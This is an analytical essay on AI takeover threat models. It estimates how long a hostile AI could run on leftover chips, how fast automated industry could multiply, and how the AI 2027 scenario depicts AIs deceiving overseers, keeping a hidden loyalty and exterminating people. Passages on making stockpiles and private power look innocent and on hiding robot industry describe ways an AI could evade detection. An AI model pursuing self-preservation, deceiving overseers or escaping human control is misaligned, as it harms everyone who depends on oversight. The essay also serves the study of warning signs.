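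So computers can do very well without people for a couple of years, and perhaps better than with them. But electronics wear out, and two years of data can't show when that would start. If failure rates stayed constant, half of the servers on land would still be working after about 24 years, and half of the undersea servers after more than 200, which is absurd. The cylinder also got its electricity through a cable from the shore, where people were still running the grid.

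AI chips run hotter and fail more often. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. In its paper on the model, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, or about one every three hours. Around 220 came from faults in the chips or their memory. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Software handled the other interruptions, but restarting a job on healthy machines doesn't repair the faulty ones.

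If all 220 faults had been permanent, Meta would have been losing chips at about 9% a year and would have had half left after roughly seven and a half years. Some of the faults were probably temporary, so a careful AI might lose chips more slowly. It could also run its chips more gently than a company in a hurry to train a model.

Kokolis and colleagues at Meta later published 11 months of data from two research clusters that used Nvidia's older A100 chip. One cluster had about 6.5 server failures per thousand servers per day, and the other about 2.3. Many such failures need only a restart, and others need a new cable or part. If every failure had been permanent, half the servers would have been gone after three and a half months in the worse cluster and ten months in the better one.

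These records give half-lives (the time in which half the machines fail) ranging from a few months to a few decades. The difference depends mostly on how many faults software can fix without physical repair.

### How long a surplus would last

If the half-life stays constant, the time until the AI runs short is

time left = half-life × log₂(stock ÷ minimum needed).

The logarithm counts how many times the stock can halve before it reaches the minimum. Suppose that an AI population needs at least 100,000 chips and starts with 10 million, which is 100 times as many. With a half-life of 7 years, close to the figure from Meta's training run, it has

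7 × log₂(100) ≈ 46.5 years.

The table shows how the answer changes with other half-lives and surpluses. The shortest half-life comes from counting every failure in Meta's worse A100 cluster as permanent, and the longest comes from Microsoft's servers on land.

| Half-life | Years left with 10 times the minimum | Years left with 100 times | Years left with 1,000 times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.5 months | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
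| 7 years | 23.3 | 46.5 | 69.8 |
| 24 years | 79.7 | 159.5 | 239.2 |

An AI preparing to run on leftover chips would gain more from maintaining them well than from stockpiling more. Doubling the stock adds only one half-life, or 7 years in the main example, while doubling the chips' half-life doubles the whole period the AI could keep running.

More efficient software would help as well. If the AI found a way to do the same work with half the chips, its minimum would halve and it would gain another 7 years. If it could do this at least once every 7 years, its useful computing power wouldn't fall, although such gains would presumably run out eventually.

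The calculation assumes that all 10 million chips fail as quickly as chips in use. But an AI could run only the 100,000 it needed and leave the others switched off. About 10,000 of the running chips would fail each year, so if stored chips never aged, the other 9.9 million would last for about 1,000 years. Stored chips do age, but even if half of them went bad every 30 years, the supply would last nearly 140 years, provided that something could carry the replacements to the right servers and install them.

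However, the formula may also be too generous. Machines often fail at a fairly steady rate for years and then start to wear out, so a 20-year-old chip may be much more likely to fail within a year than a new one. If most of the chips wore out at about the same age, a large surplus of running chips would add little time.

An AI that rationed its chips would also think more slowly. If it instead ran all of them from the first day, it would do half of their total lifetime computing in the first 7 years, and after 23 years only a tenth of the chips would be left. It would therefore have good reason to start immediately on any difficult problem it needed to solve, such as how to make new chips.

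### The part that fails first

Chips need power, cooling and connections to other chips, so the AI would stop when it ran short of any of these.

Suppose a server needs four parts, each with a half-life of 7 years, and stops for good when any of them fails. The server's half-life is then only 1.75 years, and a 100-fold surplus of servers lasts less than 12 years. If robots can combine working parts from broken servers, the supply of each part lasts 46.5 years. Swapping parts would therefore quadruple how long the AI could run without new chips.

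Robots might well be the first thing to run out, since most of the world's 40,000 humanoids would fail within a year unless they could repair one another. Robot arms bolted to the floor of a data centre could last longer, and swapping a standard server is much easier than repairing a power line, but these arms couldn't fetch spare parts from another city.

Some failures would stop thousands of chips at once. If the cooling in a data centre fails, the servers can overheat and shut down within minutes, however many spare chips are in the building. If sites had a half-life of one year, an AI with only one site would have a 50% chance of losing it within a year. With 100 independent sites, it would take about six and a half years to get down to the last one.

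Large power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity on the grid, would be especially hard to replace. *Solar Storms* explains that manufacturers take two to four years to build one. Each has to suit the electrical characteristics of its part of the grid and the local weather, and fit past every bridge and tunnel on the way to the site, so one transformer can't simply replace another. Transformers usually last for decades, but a severe solar storm could destroy several at once.

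How long the electricity lasted would depend heavily on the type of power plant. A coal plant needs regular fuel deliveries, and a gas plant needs somebody to keep the pipeline working. A hydroelectric dam can generate power for as long as the river flows and its machinery works. A nuclear reactor typically runs for 18 to 24 months between refuellings, but it shuts itself down if something goes wrong, and losing a stable grid connection can be enough to trigger a shutdown. The LessWrong commenter who thought the AI would survive estimated that hydroelectric and nuclear plants could run by themselves for weeks or months.

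Supply and demand on a power grid have to match from moment to moment, so if people vanished and nobody took over, a widespread failure within days seems quite likely. But an AI that had prepared might disconnect its own power plants and data centres from the rest of the grid. It could also use much less fuel than people had. A coal plant with enough fuel for 60 days at full output could run for about 200 days at 30%, if it stayed equally efficient and machines could handle the coal and ash.

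Solar power avoids the fuel problem. Rooftop panels last 25 to 30 years or more and lose only about half a percent of their output a year, but the inverters that convert their electricity into the form most equipment uses often fail after 10 to 15 years, and batteries may not last even that long. An AI might redesign its servers to run directly from the panels in daylight and switch off at night, so that battery life would no longer limit how many years it could keep running.

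The 46-year figure is therefore plausible for chips but not yet for an AI population. A large, unprepared data centre would probably stop within days or weeks, when its power or cooling failed. A small group of chips with its own solar panels and robots that could make basic repairs might last for years. Lasting for decades would depend on whether the robots could keep themselves working.

### Relearning how to make chips

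To become self-sufficient, the AI would have to make new chips before the old ones ran out.

Leading chip plants already automate much of their work. Vehicles on overhead tracks carry silicon wafers between machines in sealed boxes, and software routes each box. In the conversation with Cotra, Lee supposes that most of the routine tasks have already been automated. People are still there because machines sometimes break, including in the middle of the night, and repairing them takes very specific knowledge.

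He is therefore a little sceptical that automation would bring chip makers large gains. Collier, who interviewed them, thinks chip makers have a strong incentive to automate, because demand for chips may rise enormously and America lacks trained people to staff new plants. Cotra says that AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading chips. She expects automation to help mainly by letting companies build more plants, even if each one ran no faster.

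If Lee is right about what the remaining workers do, the plant would eventually break down for good without their repairs, even if those repairs are a tiny share of the work.

Lee guesses that restarting the plants might take decades if their workforce vanished, because the workers' knowledge is so hard to replace. TSMC's first plant in Arizona is the closest real test of how easily that knowledge can be transferred, although TSMC still had its experienced workers in Taiwan. TSMC announced the plant in 2020 and planned to begin production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed this to 2025 because there weren't enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and said it would send experienced technicians from Taiwan. Production began in late 2024, and the share of usable chips was reportedly about as high as in Taiwan.

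So TSMC took more than four years to reproduce a process it already knew, with its suppliers and its own experts available to help. That supports Lee's view that the textbooks aren't enough. But much of that time was spent building and equipping the plant, which an AI could skip by taking over an existing one. And once the right people had moved to Arizona, the plant soon worked well, which suggests that the knowledge can be taught.

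One of Cotra's answers to Lee is that companies may already have trained AI on the technicians' work because it was profitable. The AI would then have learned it while the technicians were still alive and could correct its mistakes. Lee accepts that this might happen, and that one AI could end up holding all the information the others needed.

This would solve the problem only for the tasks that companies had automated. Collier points out that developers may have less incentive to train AI to do the work of the many suppliers further up the chain. Even if AI could replace all of a plant's technicians, the plant would still stop without the right chemicals.

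Cotra's other answer is that a capable AI could read the textbooks and work out the rest by trial and error. This could be much faster than human learning, since copies of the AI could share everything they found. But they could not speed up every experiment. A modern wafer takes roughly three months to go through all the steps in a chip plant, so in 20 years an AI could complete only about 80 full production runs in sequence. It could try many variations in each run and test single steps more quickly, which would help a lot. But it would also use up chemicals and spare parts that it couldn't yet replace.

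### Settling for simpler chips

The AI wouldn't have to copy today's chip industry. Byrnes argues that people designed the industry's supply chains to make chips cheaply, and that a company would never accept a simple but extremely slow method. An AI that only wanted to survive might accept such a method.

Byrnes's example is electron-beam lithography. The most advanced plants print patterns on wafers with extreme ultraviolet light, using some of the most complicated machines ever built. A much simpler machine can draw even finer patterns with an electron beam, but it traces them bit by bit, so each wafer takes far longer. Byrnes imagines an AI filling warehouses of a square kilometre or more with millions of these machines to make up for their slowness. Some machines would already exist, because chip makers use electron beams to make the templates for ordinary lithography.

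If the AI only needed to replace failed chips, it might not need millions of machines. In the earlier example, 100,000 running chips with a half-life of 7 years lose about 10,000 a year. If one electron-beam machine took a year to draw all the patterns for one wafer, and 30 chips from each wafer worked, about 330 machines would be enough. These production figures are invented, but they illustrate why keeping the AI running might take a much smaller industry than the one people use to supply a growing market.

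Older chip designs would be easier still to make, because their larger transistors don't need such fine patterns or such clean conditions. They use more electricity for the same amount of computing, but an AI with plenty of solar panels and few chips might accept that.

But drawing the patterns is only one part of making a chip. The AI would still need very pure silicon, light- or electron-sensitive coatings, vacuum pumps, and ways to etch the wafer and add thin layers of other materials, all of which have their own suppliers. Making a simpler chip would remove some of these dependencies but may leave dozens. *One does not simply replace the humans* argues similarly that to mass-produce robots by itself, an AI would have to run everything from silicon mining and metal casting to chip manufacturing and final assembly, and that the logistics would take a lot of time.

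That piece assumes the AI would do all this while people were still around, and so concludes that it would probably be better off keeping them. Leftover computers weaken the argument because the AI could do some of the slow work after people were gone, with nobody to interfere. But it would have no human help, and its computers would be wearing out.

### Does a stockpile end dependence?

A stockpile of chips increases an AI population's unattended endurance but doesn't make it self-sufficient, because the stockpile runs out. The extra time helps only if the AI can learn to make chips before then. If Lee's "decades" meant 30 years, an AI that could keep its whole system running for 46 years would succeed with 16 years to spare. An AI that started with the same number of chips would fail if its servers lasted only 12 years because it couldn't replace their parts.

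The AI would also have to estimate these numbers correctly in advance. A mistake about how long a pump lasts or how hard it is to purify silicon could be fatal, because no humans would be left to help. A cautious AI would probably want to see robots maintain a data centre and a chip plant for several years first, but one that feared being shut down might take the risk without that evidence.

People could therefore be in danger before the AI was independent of them. To attack people and keep running afterwards, the AI might only need a fairly reliable power supply, robots that could repair each other and a good plan for the rest. A fully automated chip industry could therefore come too late to serve as a warning sign.

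### Why buying chips would look normal

Outsiders would have little reason to worry about a stockpile of chips alone. AI companies already buy as many chips as they can get, and TSMC can't keep up with demand, so it makes business sense to order early and keep some in reserve. A hostile AI might not need to buy any, because it could plan to use the chips its developer and everyone else had already installed.

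Its power supply could look normal too. One LessWrong commenter asked how an AI's private infrastructure would look different from the multi-billion-dollar data centre that Amazon had bought beside a nuclear power plant. Companies want their own electricity because grid connections take a long time and interruptions are expensive. A site designed to survive without outside help would have much the same equipment as a commercial data centre designed to avoid outages.

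Governments could try to track chips, but *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* warns that people may evade chip controls by stockpiling, smuggling, or moving to places with weaker rules. It recommends monitoring energy as well, because large AI systems depend on big, visible power installations that need permits. This would work well for operating data centres, but it would miss chips in storage, which use no electricity, and might miss small sites with their own solar panels.

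Spare parts might be more revealing than chips. A company with ordinary plans can order a pump when one breaks, so it has no need for 20 years' worth of pumps, coolant and inverters at one site, or for robots that practise repairing one another with no staff in the building. These could still have innocent explanations, such as a remote location or fear of a trade war, but an inspector could ask how long the site was meant to run without deliveries and check the answer by counting the spares. Large transformers take two to four years to build, so an order for extra ones could also give people that long to find out their purpose.

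## How fast machines that build machines could multiply

An AI running on leftover hardware would have fewer working machines every year. If robots could run the mines, factories and power stations needed to make more robots, their number would grow instead, and the new robots would help build the next ones. Two recent estimates put the robot doubling time at roughly a year.

### What an input-output table records

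*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the more detailed estimate. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do, and can therefore also operate robots, but that technology otherwise stays as it is. He then calculates how fast an economy without human workers could grow.

His data come from input-output tables, which list what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting might show how much electricity, ore and machining it uses, and the entry for aircraft shows how much aluminium goes into planes. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel America would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used it to study how fast industry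 could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings each industry holds.

Von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. As a toy example, suppose there are 100 identical robots. In a year, each robot can either mine 10 tonnes of metal or build two new robots, and each new robot takes 5 tonnes. Ten of the 100 wear out every year. If 50 robots mine and 50 build, they produce 500 tonnes of metal and 100 new robots, so the population rises to 190. If 80 mine and 20 build, they make 40 new robots and leave 600 tonnes of metal unused. If 20 mine and 80 build, there is only enough metal for 40 new robots. The even split gives the fastest growth, 90% a year, which doubles the population in about 13 months.

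The real calculation does the same for hundreds of goods at once:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is the output of every industry, and g is the growth rate. For each unit of output, A gives the goods an industry uses up, D the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and K the equipment and buildings it needs. Von Neumann's method finds the largest g at which the industries' output meets their combined demand, along with the mix of industries that achieves it. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries. Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses 398 of them and adds two more, for robots and computing.

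### A doubling every year or so

Replacing the workers is a small part of the cost. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000 to make. If it replaces labour worth $30 an hour and works around the clock, it pays for itself in about six weeks. Growth depends much more on how fast factories, machines and power plants can produce more of themselves.

The table shows the doubling time in years under different assumptions. The last column adds delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, and doubles the capital needed for mining and fossil fuels.

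| How hard plants work | Labour is free | Robots and chips at expected cost | Robots and chips at ten times that cost | Expected cost, with delays and harder mining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| As they do now | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Around the clock, with normal maintenance | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Every hour of the week, without stopping | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Construction delays matter more in a fast-growing economy than in ours. If output doubles every ten months, a factory that takes two years to build ties up steel and machinery that could have more than doubled in the meantime. Even so, an average delay of two years for buildings only lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 17. Binder expects much shorter delays, and points out that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

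The figures also assume that the economy reinvests everything it makes. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because there would be nobody to staff the extra factories if they invested more. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

He considers a doubling time of about a year conservative, because today's production methods suit expensive human workers. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes the economy can drop its offices, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and use more labour wherever that saves equipment. With these changes, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. Some methods from 1947 allow faster doubling than modern ones, because older factories used many workers and relatively little machinery.

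Raw materials slow this growth less than one might expect. Mining is only about 1% of output, so the economy could cope with much poorer ores. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and switching to solar or nuclear power would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

### Starting from today's economy

Today's economy could not immediately start doubling every year, because it has plenty of restaurants and houses but too few machine-tool factories. In an economy arranged to grow as fast as possible, machinery would make up about 17% of output, compared with 1% now.

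Binder therefore also models how an economy like America's would rebuild itself if AI that could replace every worker arrived today. Investors would bid against each other for machinery and construction crews, and the prices of physical goods would rise at first. More people might work in factories while the boom lasted. Electricity supply would be among the slowest things to expand, because the industry is already large and power plants need so much equipment. It would double in about four years, and again in another two. Annual robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

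Making more use of existing buildings and machines would help only a little. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that scrapping or converting them would speed up the first doubling of electricity by a few months at most. Most of them already make things people need, and much of the rest is housing, which is little use for building factories. A hostile AI would not care about people's needs, so it could take over more than Binder's model allows.

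He also considers investors who put a small share of the economy's output each year into a separate, fully automated industry. If they invested 0.1% of output, about $30 billion a year in America, total output would still double in about twelve years. For most of that time, the automated industry would be easy to overlook in national statistics. If it doubled every year, it would be about a sixteenth the size of the ordinary economy four years before it caught up.

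### Forethought's three stages

The other estimate comes from *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

Davidson and Hadshar divide the explosion into three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work, but AI tells them how. They guess that this would make workers about twice as productive and organisations about three times as productive. The number of manual workers would also roughly double as people lost their office jobs, bringing the total increase in output to about tenfold. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. The third is nanotechnology, in which very small machines do the building.

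They estimate the doubling time at the start of the second stage in two ways. The first compares what factories produce with what the factories are worth. American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that value took the form of new factories and machines, the stock would double in

5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

They then suppose that very capable AI would make the factories two to four times as productive, which lowers the estimate to about a year or less.

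Forethought prints these two figures in billions, which must be a mistake. In Binder's series, all private equipment and structures in America are worth about $27 trillion, and a fifth of that is a plausible share for manufacturing. The mistake doesn't affect the result because the ratio is the same. A summary table also inverts the division, which would give about six months, but the text does it correctly.

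The other method asks how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back what it cost to make. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as well as the average person, might do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, since a factory normally makes robots for many years. A robot population that doubled every five months would need new factories almost immediately, and would have to build them in weeks. Allowing for this raises the estimate to one or two years. Removing the cost of human planning and management lowers it to about a year or less.

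Davidson and Hadshar are not entirely consistent about how quickly robots could double in number. They suggest "on the order of a year" in their main text but conclude with "a few years" in the appendix. Forethought reports that the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years, so even a three-year doubling would be a large change.

### A thousandfold increase

Ten doublings multiply a population by 1,024. At one doubling a year, today's 40,000 humanoids would become about 40 million in ten years, which is similar to Cotra's guess at how many people now keep AI running. Humanoids might reach that number sooner, because car and machinery factories could start making them before any robots had to copy themselves.

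Growth would also speed up if robots became easier to make. Davidson and Hadshar look at how quickly costs have fallen in other industries as production grew, and expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. For the economy as a whole, the historical figure is about three. The first three doublings would then take a year each, the next three would take six months each, the next three would take three months each, and the tenth would take six weeks:

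3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.125 ≈ 5.4 years.

| When the growth rate doubles | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---:|
| Never | 10 years |
| After every five doublings | 7.5 years |
| After every three doublings | 5.4 years |
| After every doubling | 2 years |

In the 5.4-year case, the population grows only eightfold in the first three years, then 128-fold in the remaining 2.4. People who took three years to decide whether the trend was serious would have used more than half of the time.

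### How far to trust the estimates

These two estimates agree, but they are not fully independent. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting its first method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his series. Both estimates also rest on the very large assumption that AI can replace every worker.

A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, liked the analysis but thought it showed only that an industrial explosion was possible, and very little about how likely one was. Binder partly anticipates this criticism. He thinks economists who forecast slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that they may be right. The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, even if people still did the research. Epoch AI's *Explosive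 Growth from AI*, an earlier review of the arguments, gives about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, but warns that nobody has a watertight model of economic growth.

One LessWrong commenter, responding to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, thought that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck, because their production is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that building more capacity can make up for long lead times, but he admitted that he hadn't investigated this in detail. When he later gave each industry its own delay, with extra time for getting chip plants working, the growth rate barely changed. But those delays assume that AI builds everything as fast as the best examples so far and never waits for a permit. They also leave out the years that customers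 now wait for transformers, which Binder attributes to queues.

Another commenter asked who would buy all these products if people didn't want a new car every other day. Someone replied that automated factories on an alien planet could keep expanding whether or not the local animals wanted anything. That reply is weak for an economy that people control, but it works for a hostile AI, which would build machines for its own use.

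Binder's finding about existing buildings and machines also challenges Forethought's expectation that they will noticeably speed up robot production. Carl Feynman, an engineer, thinks both estimates are too slow. He commented that most industrial processes run faster when the machines are smaller, and that a miniature economy might double in about five weeks.

### Growth after dependence has ended

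These estimates start at the point where AI no longer needs people, so they don't directly show how quickly or visibly that dependence would end. If people waited to act until industrial output started doubling every year, the machines might already have been able to operate without them for some time.

How long this would take depends on the size of the smallest industry that could maintain and copy itself. Suppose a fully automated industry becomes self-sufficient at a certain size and then doubles every year, while ordinary American manufacturing output stays at $2.6 trillion a year.

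| Size when it becomes self-sufficient | Share of American manufacturing | Years until it matches the rest |
|---|---:|---:|
| $26 million a year | 0.001% | 16.6 |
| $2.6 billion a year | 0.1% | 10 |
| $26 billion a year | 1% | 6.6 |
| $260 billion a year | 10% | 3.3 |

An industry that made $26 million of goods a year could fit in one ordinary factory. If an industry that small could sustain itself, an AI's dependence on people could end more than a decade before the boom, with little for outsiders to notice. A $260 billion industry would have its own mines, chip plants and power grid, all of which somebody would first have had to build or automate. National output might still look normal, but the construction and the robot orders would be hard to miss.

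We can't use Binder's equations to determine which of these is closer to the truth, because they give the same growth rate for an economy of any size. This is because in the equations a thousandth of a steel mill makes a thousandth as much steel, which isn't true of real steel mills.

### The smallest industry that could copy itself

A self-copying factory has to make all its own parts and every tool needed to make them. *Are self replicating machines feasible* calls this closure and describes near-total closure as the most critical requirement.

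Feynman's *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024) describes "the entire economy" as the smallest technological system that can reproduce itself. One reply disputes this on the grounds that an economy without pianos or piano teachers would still reproduce itself. An AI population could also do without farms, schools and hospitals, and almost everything in Binder's fastest-growing economy is heavy industry. But the AIs would still need a great many kinds of mines and factories.

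Feynman's own machine avoids most of the list by importing what it can't make. It is a metal box a metre across that weighs about 50 kilograms and contains robot arms and small machine tools. An ordinary machinist would need about a year to build a complete machine shop. Feynman assumes that tools a fifth of the usual size work five times as fast, that the box works four times as many hours as a person, and that its arms are half as quick as human hands. On these assumptions, it would copy itself in about five weeks.

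Steel and lubricant make up 98% of the box's supplies by weight. The rest includes the electronics, copper wire and grinding wheels, and arrives in a package of about a kilogram for each copy. The AI that runs the box is in a data centre elsewhere. The box makes nearly all of itself by weight, but it would stop multiplying as soon as the packages stopped coming. One commenter thought almost all of the difficulty was in these inputs, especially the electronics.

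Even the steel would have to come from a mill much larger than the box, because molten steel loses heat too quickly in small quantities. Feynman guesses that a batch smaller than a cubic metre makes no sense. A mill making five one-cubic-metre batches a day could supply about 15,000 boxes.

Engineers have proposed other self-copying machines, mostly for use in space. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), from a NASA study, describes a factory on the Moon that could mine, manufacture and build duplicates of itself. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, list this factory at 100 tons with a copying time of one year. They also list a design of about 20 kilograms that would copy itself in four or five months, and a space probe of 443 tons that would take 54 years. Nobody has built any of them. Freitas and Merkle explain that the NASA study assumed the lunar factory's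 weight, partly because NASA could expect to launch that much, so the figure is not evidence that 100 tons would be enough.

People planning Mars settlements face the same problem, since supplies from Earth would be slow and expensive. *How to Industrialize Mars* (2018) describes Australia's main steelworks, which employs 16,000 people and makes about three million tonnes a year, and judges that it probably wouldn't be big enough for a self-sustaining city. The settlers would also need at least basic chip plants. An AI population might manage with less industry because it wouldn't have to keep people alive, but it would need more computing.

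These sizes range from something one person could lift to something larger than a steelworks. The small designs depend on imported electronics or exist only on paper, so they are weak evidence that a small industry could be self-sufficient. With technology close to today's, the smallest self-sufficient industry seems much more likely to be large, mainly because making chips takes so many materials and machines.

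But an AI population can survive without growing, so it needs less than Binder's growth figures might suggest. If each of the 100 robots in the example did a tenth as much work, together they could still replace the ten that wore out every year. Smaller, less efficient steel mills might therefore be enough.

A large minimum would also give less warning if the AI took over existing mines, grids and chip plants. The AI would then mainly have to add robots and computers, which together make up only about 2% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Tens of millions of new robots would still be very visible, although people might see them as an ordinary investment boom.

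### One task in twenty

Binder considers a case where machines can do 19 of every 20 tasks. The workers freed from those 19 could move to the remaining one, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. He expects that by then somebody would probably have automated the last tasks too.

This is a good answer to the objection that a few hard-to-automate tasks would prevent rapid growth, but it doesn't show that the economy could do without people. Suppose 100 workers spend equal time on 20 tasks, and machines take over 19 of them. Five workers can then produce what all 100 did before. If the other 95 join them on the remaining task, output can grow twentyfold, but the economy still employs all 100 people. If they all left, output would fall to zero, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model.

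A few tasks that are hard to automate could therefore give people a lot of warning. A twentyfold increase takes a little over four doublings, all of which would happen while the machines still needed human workers. In Forethought's first stage, output also rises about tenfold while people do the physical work throughout.

That warning depends on the AI choosing to expand the industry. In the example, an industry that stayed at its original size would need only five workers instead of 100, and there would be no boom. An AI that prioritized its own safety over output might choose to keep the industry at that size, since it would have only five people left to replace.

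## AI 2027: a robot economy built in public

A hostile AI might keep its industry small to avoid attention, or it might build openly and as fast as it could because governments had asked it to. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known story about the second possibility. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it that April, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It has two endings, and in the "race" ending everyone dies.

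AI 2027 uses that date because its writers thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to overtake people, although their median dates were somewhat later.

### From a leaked memo to a million robots a month

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, leads the world in AI. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that its newest system, Agent-4, may be working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

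Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose real purpose is to protect Agent-4. Within weeks the most powerful people in Washington are taking Agent-5's advice. According to AI 2027, the end of December 2027 is probably when people lose their last realistic hope of deciding what happens to them.

At this point in the story there is no robot economy. Agent-5 depends on people for everything physical, and they could probably still switch it off if they tried. AI 2027 explains in a note that Agent-5 waits because it would lose very little by delaying but could lose everything in a failed coup, since people still have nuclear weapons and more physical power.

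In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and China's AI makes the same case about America in Beijing. Both governments open special economic zones, where AI plans the work and officials waive the usual rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI come to the zones for very high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they build factories. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month, about 20 times the rate at which factories installed industrial robots in 2025.

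AI 2027 compares the build-out to the Second World War, when America and other countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks. It guesses that a million superintelligences could manage a similar conversion about five times as fast. American factories made roughly 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944. At five times the speed, that sixteenfold increase would take less than ten months. The comparison best suits the early part of the build-out, when people would still do the physical work, as they did during the war.

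In 2029 the two countries agree to stop the arms race, and a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1 replaces their existing AIs. The deal is a sham, since Consensus-1 serves the hostile AIs that designed it. By late 2029 the zones are overcrowded, new ones are opening around the world, and people realise they are obsolete. A few people still sell things to the robot economy, such as old equipment for scrap.

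The story gives no exact date for the end of dependence, but it must fall between mid-2028, when human workers are still building the factories, and late 2029. If output started at a million robots a month and doubled over 2029, the zones would add about 17 million robots that year. Under the more generous of the earlier assumptions about humanoids (20 hours of work a day, with 5% under repair), these robots could replace about 57 million workers. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep AI running today, so this rough calculation is consistent with the story's timing, provided the robots are as skilled as the people.

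In 2030 the factories spread into areas where people live. After about three months, Consensus-1 decides that people are in the way. It attacks with biological weapons it has already spread in secret. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

### Visible machines, hidden aims

Outsiders in the story can see nearly all of the machinery, but very little of what the AI intends to do with it.

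| Date | What outsiders could see | What they could not see |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | The leaked memo and the backlash | Whether the memo was right |
| November–December 2027 | Officials relying on Agent-5 | Agent-5's loyalty to Agent-4 |
| 2028 | Zones, investment, a million robots a month | A secret agreement between the American and Chinese AIs |
| 2029 | A peace deal, more zones, human obsolescence | Consensus-1's real aims |
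| Early 2030 | Factories spreading into human areas | The decision to attack |

In "AI 2027", AI's dependence on humans ends gradually and publicly, over about a year. By late 2029, people know that the AIs would overpower them in a fight. The AI then uses its independence suddenly. A single AI chooses when this happens, whereas in Christiano's account of sudden collapse, a shock makes many systems fail together.

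Waiting also helps the AI because people trust it more with each week without an attack. They are therefore most confident when they are in the most danger, and they ridicule the AI safety researchers who predicted disaster.

People could use only the first two or three months of the warning, although the leaked memo came about two years before they became obsolete. After those months, they still had the physical means to stop the AI, but the officials who would have given the order were taking its advice. The last good chance to refuse the first robot zone had passed before it opened.

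### Hiding the robots in one country

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a post on LessWrong, begins instead from the expectation that people would see an AI building ordinary robots and factories and attack before they were finished. Until then the AI would rely on a few data centres, which people could bomb, sabotage or cut off from electricity. Nanotechnology therefore appeals to writers about AI takeover, since an AI might develop it secretly within weeks.

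Many readers find nanotechnology far-fetched, so the post describes how an AI could take over without it. The AI first takes power in one country, perhaps by advising the winner of an election or staging a coup, and rules through human puppets. It then has robots build more robots there, and finally attacks the rest of the world.

The AI is most vulnerable while it is building its industry. The post allows about a year for this, with chip plants as the main difficulty. The AI would tend to build underground, and might hack other countries to stop them from finding out. But its industry would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy, which the post says could be difficult to hide.

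That seems an understatement. If the AI's industry doubled every year, a country with a sixteenth of the world's output would need four years to match the world's present total. The AI would have to obtain enormous amounts of ore and equipment. Underground factories can't use sunlight, so they would need fuel or nuclear reactors, and they would also need some way to get rid of their heat. Foreign governments would have several years to notice, and other AIs could use the delay to take over other countries.

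*AI 2027* avoids this problem by having humans welcome the robots. The two countries best able to bomb the zones are both building them, and each believes its AI is on its side. The rest of the world is horrified by the arms build-up but does nothing effective about it.

A strike is still possible. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, considers what China might do if it knew America would reach superintelligence three months before China did. It might attack American data centres, or the danger of an attack might lead to a deal. But that crisis would come before the robots, and fear of America would cause it. People who see a robot economy will attack it only if they think it threatens them and have the means to act.

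### How fast the factories could go up

In May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat raised a common doubt with Kokotajlo in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). He argued that a superintelligence might know how to build robot plumbers but would still need land and supply chains, which people control. He would bet that getting from the design to large numbers of factories would take five to ten years.

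Kokotajlo called this reasonable but expected the build-out to go much faster. He asked Douthat to imagine a president whose AI advisers say they can transform the economy in one year without red tape or ten years with it, while China races ahead. The president would probably waive the rules.

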